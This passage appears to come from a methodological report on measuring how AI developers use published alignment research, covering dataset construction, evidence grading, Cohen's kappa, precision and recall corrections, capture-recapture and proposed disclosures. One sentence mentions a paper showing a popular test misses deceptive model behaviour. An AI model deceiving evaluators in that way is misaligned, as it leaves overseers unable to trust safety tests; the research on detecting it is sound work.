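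A fourth list has 521 papers and blog posts, drawn from yearly reviews of AI safety research. It is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on where the authors worked.

| List | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues, 80 papers | January 2022 to July 2024 | Most research led from outside three companies, and anything not written up as a paper |
| Strauss and colleagues, 1,178 papers | January 2020 to March 2025 | Papers with no author at the eleven institutions, which excludes most work by nonprofits |
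| Yearly reviews, 521 papers and posts | 2019 to 2025 | Whatever the reviewers overlooked, and most older work, since more than half the entries are from 2025 |

None of these lists goes back far enough to include the 2017 paper on RLHF, which may be the most widely used alignment paper. Adding it by hand would bias the dataset, because the analyst would be choosing it for its success. A better fix is to move the start date back and add every paper from the earlier years that meets the same written rule.

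A sensible procedure is to merge the lists, remove duplicates, fill the gaps by a fixed rule and draw a random sample. The analyst can sample separately by year and by whether an author worked for an AI developer, so that there are enough papers with and without such an author to compare. The analyst should publish the dated list before anyone opens a system card.

### Define a link and grade the evidence

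The simplest unit to count is one paper used by one developer, however many models or documents mention it. With 300 papers and 12 developers, there are 3,600 pairs to check. Counting pairs keeps copied references from inflating the total, and the analyst can still record the date of the first evidence for each pair.

Most of the 3,600 pairs will have no evidence of use, and the analyst should label them "no record" rather than "not used". *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by volunteers who were shortening the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026. The volunteers tended to delete any statement that no other file used, but of 454,574 such statements, 96.5 per cent were used within their own file. A search of public documents can similarly miss an AI developer's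 use of research, since much of that use happens inside the company.

The pairs that do have evidence need a grade for how strong it is.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer describes using the paper's method, data or test on a particular model | A system card that reports scores on a published honesty test |
| B | The developer names a method but not the paper, which the analyst has to identify | A model card that mentions RLHF without a reference |
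| C | The developer cites the paper without describing a use | A background reference in a technical report |
| D | Only a resemblance suggests a use | A safety framework that repeats an unusual phrase from a paper |

Some statements are too vague to grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, which describes publishing the company's own findings "while borrowing learnings presented by other academic institutions". Amazon may well have learned a lot from academics, but this statement can't be linked to any paper.

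For each link, the analyst should save the passage and a dated copy of the document. The analyst should also record the paper's role, any change to the method, the purpose, and where the authors worked at the time. The written rules should exclude mentions that only contrast a method with the company's own.

### Have two people code the links

Two people should apply the rules separately, without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading if most cases are of one kind. Suppose each coder reads 100 passages and marks 80 as background and 20 as uses, and they agree on 84. Two people who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

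kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.5 is mediocre. The coders should discuss where they differed, rewrite the rules and try again on new passages.

Language models can help with the search. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents made it easier to find information about companies' practices for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of a yearly ranking of how much AI companies disclose. The researchers still reviewed every item the agents found.

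Planning a dataset that needs many expert judgements would be a mistake. The compiler of the 2023–2024 list hoped safety researchers would score each paper for quality, but gave up, largely because scorers seemed too hard to find.

### Ask the developers

Two coders can agree that a system card describes the use of a paper and both be wrong, so the analyst should also check a sample of links with company employees. Researchers have done this for patents by surveying inventors. The analyst can briefly ask whether the employee's team used the paper, what for, and when the employee first learned of it. The sample should include papers with no recorded link, to catch missed uses, and a few placebo papers.

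Companies sometimes answer fixed questions from outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question about which safeguards a company requires when its own staff use its most advanced models. One option is logging all inputs and outputs and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. A question about which of 20 papers a team had used could take the same form.

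Asking companies can also reveal new information. When the transparency index first asked them to submit reports, in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. But Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for 6 of the 13 companies they scored in 2025, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Companies that reply to a survey about research probably also disclose more in public, so their replies may make the public documents look more complete than they are.

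### From links to an estimate

With precision and recall for the dataset, the correction takes one line. If an analyst has recorded R links, then R × precision of them are correct. These correct links are also a share of all real uses, and that share is the recall. So:

estimated uses = recorded links × precision / recall

Suppose a dataset records 200 links, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4. Then 200 × 0.6 = 120 of the links are correct, and the analyst would estimate 120 / 0.4 = 300 uses in total, of which the dataset missed 180.

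Epidemiologists make the same correction when they count cases of a disease from medical records. Bollaerts, Rekkas and colleagues (2020), in *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies*, give the example of a bowel obstruction in children in Ottawa, where a search of billing and diagnosis codes flagged 185 children. Precision was 72.4 per cent and recall 89.3 per cent, which gives 185 × 0.724 / 0.893 = 150 cases, the number confirmed from doctors' records. The numbers had to match because both rates were calculated from those confirmed cases. In a new setting, the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurate the two rates are there.

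Both rates must refer to the same unit and the same definition of use. The inventor surveys gave one error rate for patents and another for citations, so this formula could not combine them. But the rates can come from separate samples. To estimate precision, the analyst checks a random sample of recorded links, much as the method in *Reporting incidence from a surveillance system* confirms a random sample of reported disease cases and scales the total to match. To estimate recall, the analyst needs a sample of real uses found without relying on the recorded links.

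It helps to measure precision separately for each grade. Suppose 80 of the 200 links are grade A and 90 per cent of them are correct, while the other 120 are weaker and only 40 per cent correct. That gives 72 + 48 = 120 correct links, as before, but a reader can see that most of the errors are among the weaker links.

Small samples leave a wide margin of error. If the precision of 0.6 came from checking 100 links and the recall of 0.4 from checking 50 known uses, the 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 300 would run from roughly 205 to 435. Most of that uncertainty comes from recall, so any extra time is better spent finding more known uses than checking more links.

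### Estimating recall when labs keep their methods secret

Nobody outside a company has a full list of the papers it has used, but researchers can estimate what share of them a dataset has found by testing it against a partial list from another source. Medical librarians test their searches this way. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes a test on 1,456 clinical trials that earlier reviews had identified. One search found 1,422 of them, or 98 per cent.

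For alignment papers, the known uses could come from interviews with current or former staff, talks by engineers, court documents, or technical reports that a company publishes later. If interviews reveal 50 uses and the dataset already had 20 of them, its estimated recall is 20 / 50 = 0.4.

Some evaluators also publish lists of what they have learned from. In *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*, the evaluation team at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, lists papers it considers important and says reading others' work has improved its own tests. A system card would rarely reveal this influence. But the list only recommends papers, so an analyst would have to ask the team which ones it had used in a test for a developer.

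Statisticians know this calculation as capture-recapture, because biologists first used it to count fish. With two incomplete lists of the same things, the estimated total is:

total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both

The dataset has 120 correct links, the interviews have 50 uses and 20 appear in both, so the estimated total is 120 × 50 / 20 = 300, the same as before. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reviews a version of this method with more than two lists, which researchers use to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery. In the United Kingdom, the police, charities and other organisations had recorded 2,744 potential victims, and the government used the overlaps between their lists to estimate a total of 10,000 to 13,000.

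The analyst has to remove false links before applying the formula. Using all 200 recorded links instead of the 120 correct ones would have given an estimate of 500. Takamatsu and colleagues point out that when the other list is complete and correct, false matches inflate the estimate by a factor of exactly 1 / precision, which here is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

The more serious difficulty is that the two lists must be independent, so a use on one list must be no more likely than any other to be on the second. Public documents and interviews are unlikely to meet this condition, because engineers will talk most freely about methods their company has already described in public. The lists will therefore overlap too much, and the recall estimate will be too high. Suppose staff will discuss only half of a company's uses, and the documents record 40 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest.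 True recall is then 25 per cent, and the estimate should be 120 / 0.25 = 480 uses rather than 300.

Lists can also overlap too little. In earlier work on mathematics textbooks, Takamatsu and colleagues extracted citations by label and by name, and only 21.4 per cent of those found by label were also found by name. An author needs only one of the two to cite a result, so the small overlap did not mean that most citations were missing. The same problem would arise if a company named a method in either its system card or its technical report, but seldom in both.

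The data can't show how strongly the lists depend on each other, because the evidence would be in the uses missing from both. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) estimates casualties from two human rights lists and handles this problem by repeating the estimate under several assumptions about how far the lists tend to catch the same people. The estimated total rises as the assumed tendency gets stronger. An alignment analyst could similarly report that 200 links with a precision of 0.6 imply 200 uses if recall is 0.6, 300 if it is 0.4, and 600 if it is 0.2.

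Another check is to pick a developer that publishes almost everything about its training and compare the uses found in its model card alone with those in its full report. This measures the recall of model cards, although an open developer probably writes fuller cards than a secretive one.

### How unequal disclosure reverses a ranking

Using a single recall figure for all developers can give a good estimate of total use but rank the developers in the wrong order. Suppose that no links are false and that Lab A has used 50 papers and discloses a lot, so the dataset records 40 of them (80 per cent). Lab B has used 100 papers but discloses little, so the dataset records only 20 (20 per cent).

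| | Lab A | Lab B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers used | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded links | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Estimate using the overall recall | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Estimate using each lab's own recall | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Lab A has twice as many links even though Lab B used twice as many papers. Correcting both with the overall recall of 40 per cent gets the total right but leaves the labs in the wrong order. Fixing the order requires a separate recall figure for each lab. Bollaerts and colleagues similarly advise that medical studies measure error rates separately in the groups they compare.

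Takamatsu and colleagues found that a uniform correction for missing links can be less accurate than no correction. Their textbooks contained 821 items that nothing else cited. When they removed a tenth of the citations at random, the number rose to 889, and the correction brought it back to 821. When they removed the citations between different books, the number rose to 878, but the same correction lowered it to 494.

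Real companies differ widely in how much they disclose. In the 2025 transparency index, the average score was about 40 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. These scores can't be used as recall figures, because the index also covers topics like water use and whistleblower protection. But they suggest that ranking IBM and xAI by recorded links would mostly measure openness. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Meta's score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025 and Mistral's by 37, although changes in the indicators may explain part of this.

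Recall also differs by type of research, since system cards name far more tests than training methods. Comparing the two across several developers requires a recall figure for each type at each developer, which takes many more interviews. If a company reveals nothing about a type of research, its recall there is zero and no formula can recover the missing uses.

### Splitting credit among papers

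One use often draws on several papers. A developer might train a model with a variant of DPO that builds on both the DPO paper and earlier work on RLHF. The analyst could give each paper full credit, which shows how many uses each one contributed to, but then the credits add up to more than the number of uses. Dividing each use equally among its papers fixes the total, but a paper's share then depends on how many others the developer cites. A paper cited with nine others gets a tenth of the credit it would get alone.

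Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half the credit. This reduced their total by about two-fifths, because many papers had co-authors at other institutions. The rule is easy to apply, though it gives the person who had the main idea no more credit than someone who ran one experiment.

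These shares don't measure how much a paper mattered. If a method needed two papers, removing either would have prevented it, so each deserves full credit in that sense. If either paper alone would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing. An equal split gives each paper half the credit in both cases. A report can reasonably use full credit when describing a single paper and split credit when adding up a funder's papers, as long as it specifies which it used.

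### Hires, conversations and abandoned projects

Many ideas reach companies through people. A lab may hire a paper's author, or one of its engineers may hear about the work in conversation and never read it. Consultants gave industrial labs a lot of research help that the labs' patents didn't cite, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to be different. An analyst can record whether any of a paper's authors later joined each developer, but a hire shows only that the idea could have reached the developer that way. In interviews, asking how the team first learned of an idea is better than asking whether it read the paper.

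Negative results, like Castellano's battery paper, are even harder to trace. If a paper shows that a popular test misses deceptive behaviour, a company might stop using the test without saying why. An analyst could check a company's successive system cards for tests that disappear soon after such a paper is published. These disappearances are only leads, since companies also drop tests that have become too easy. Interviewers should therefore ask what the team decided against and what persuaded it.

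### What happens once citations count

If funders start to reward links, people will try to get them. A researcher might ask a friend at a company to add a reference, and a company might cite popular researchers it hopes to hire. Background citations would probably increase first because they take a company little effort. Grade A links are harder to inflate because the company has to describe what it did. Precision would still need rechecking every year or so, since an estimate made before funders rewarded links may no longer be accurate.

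Measuring links also has a subtler effect on the research itself. Tests are the easiest work to trace, so researchers who need links would have a reason to produce more tests. Comparing papers only with others of the same type reduces this incentive.

Counting could also encourage companies to publish more good safety research, as the compiler of the 2023–2024 list hoped. The transparency index results suggest that this effect may be limited. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

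### Would the lab have found the method anyway?

We cannot tell from the number of links what the labs would have done without the papers. In the example, the estimate would be 300 uses whether the labs would have missed every one of those methods or worked them all out a month later.

Even for RLHF, people who know the history well disagree about how much the research mattered. In the online discussion *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant thinks that someone else would probably have adopted the method, and that the team behind ChatGPT would have used it "or something else equally good". Another participant objects that hardly any other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT came out. The reply is that training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. Both sides accept that OpenAI used RLHF, so a better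 dataset of links wouldn't settle the argument. Even if another team would eventually have adopted RLHF, the research may have changed when and how that happened.

### Disclosures that would help

Companies could make all of this much easier by including in each system card a short table of the research they used. For each paper, the table would give the model it was used for, its purpose there and any important changes to the method. Several smaller disclosures would also help.

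| Disclosure | What it would improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A list of published tests and data used, with permanent links | Matching, and recall for tests | Staff time |
| The word "withheld" where a company won't name a training method | Telling secrecy apart from non-use | Very little |
| Training methods named after a delay, such as a year | Recall for training methods | Some help to competitors |
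| Tests the company dropped, with reasons | Finding the influence of negative results | Possible embarrassment |
| Confidential answers to an independent body that publishes only totals | Recall for each developer | Paying the body, and trusting it |

Keeping the list should take little staff time if engineers update it as they work. If a model drew on 40 papers and each entry took 15 minutes, the list would take ten hours. Reconstructing it a year later would take much longer, and outsiders would need even more time. The 2025 transparency index, which covers far more than research use, took its team a year.

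Some other drawbacks are harder to reduce. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research can also make a model more capable, so publishing it may help a competitor, and that details of some defences would help people trying to defeat them. A company can usually name a paper without revealing how it used the work, but sometimes a competitor could work out what to try from the title alone. The delay and the confidential option are meant for these cases.

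Governments could require such a table, and the rule would fit naturally in California's Senate Bill 53 or the European Union's code of practice, both of which METR mentions as relevant guidance for safety frameworks. But if companies faced penalties only for leaving papers out, their lawyers would probably cite any paper they were unsure about, as patent lawyers do. That would raise recall but lower precision, perhaps by enough to make the lists less useful than voluntary ones. Wan and colleagues still consider the drawbacks of transparency an open question. A company could help answer it by filling in the table for one model and reporting how many hours it took and what it had to withhold.
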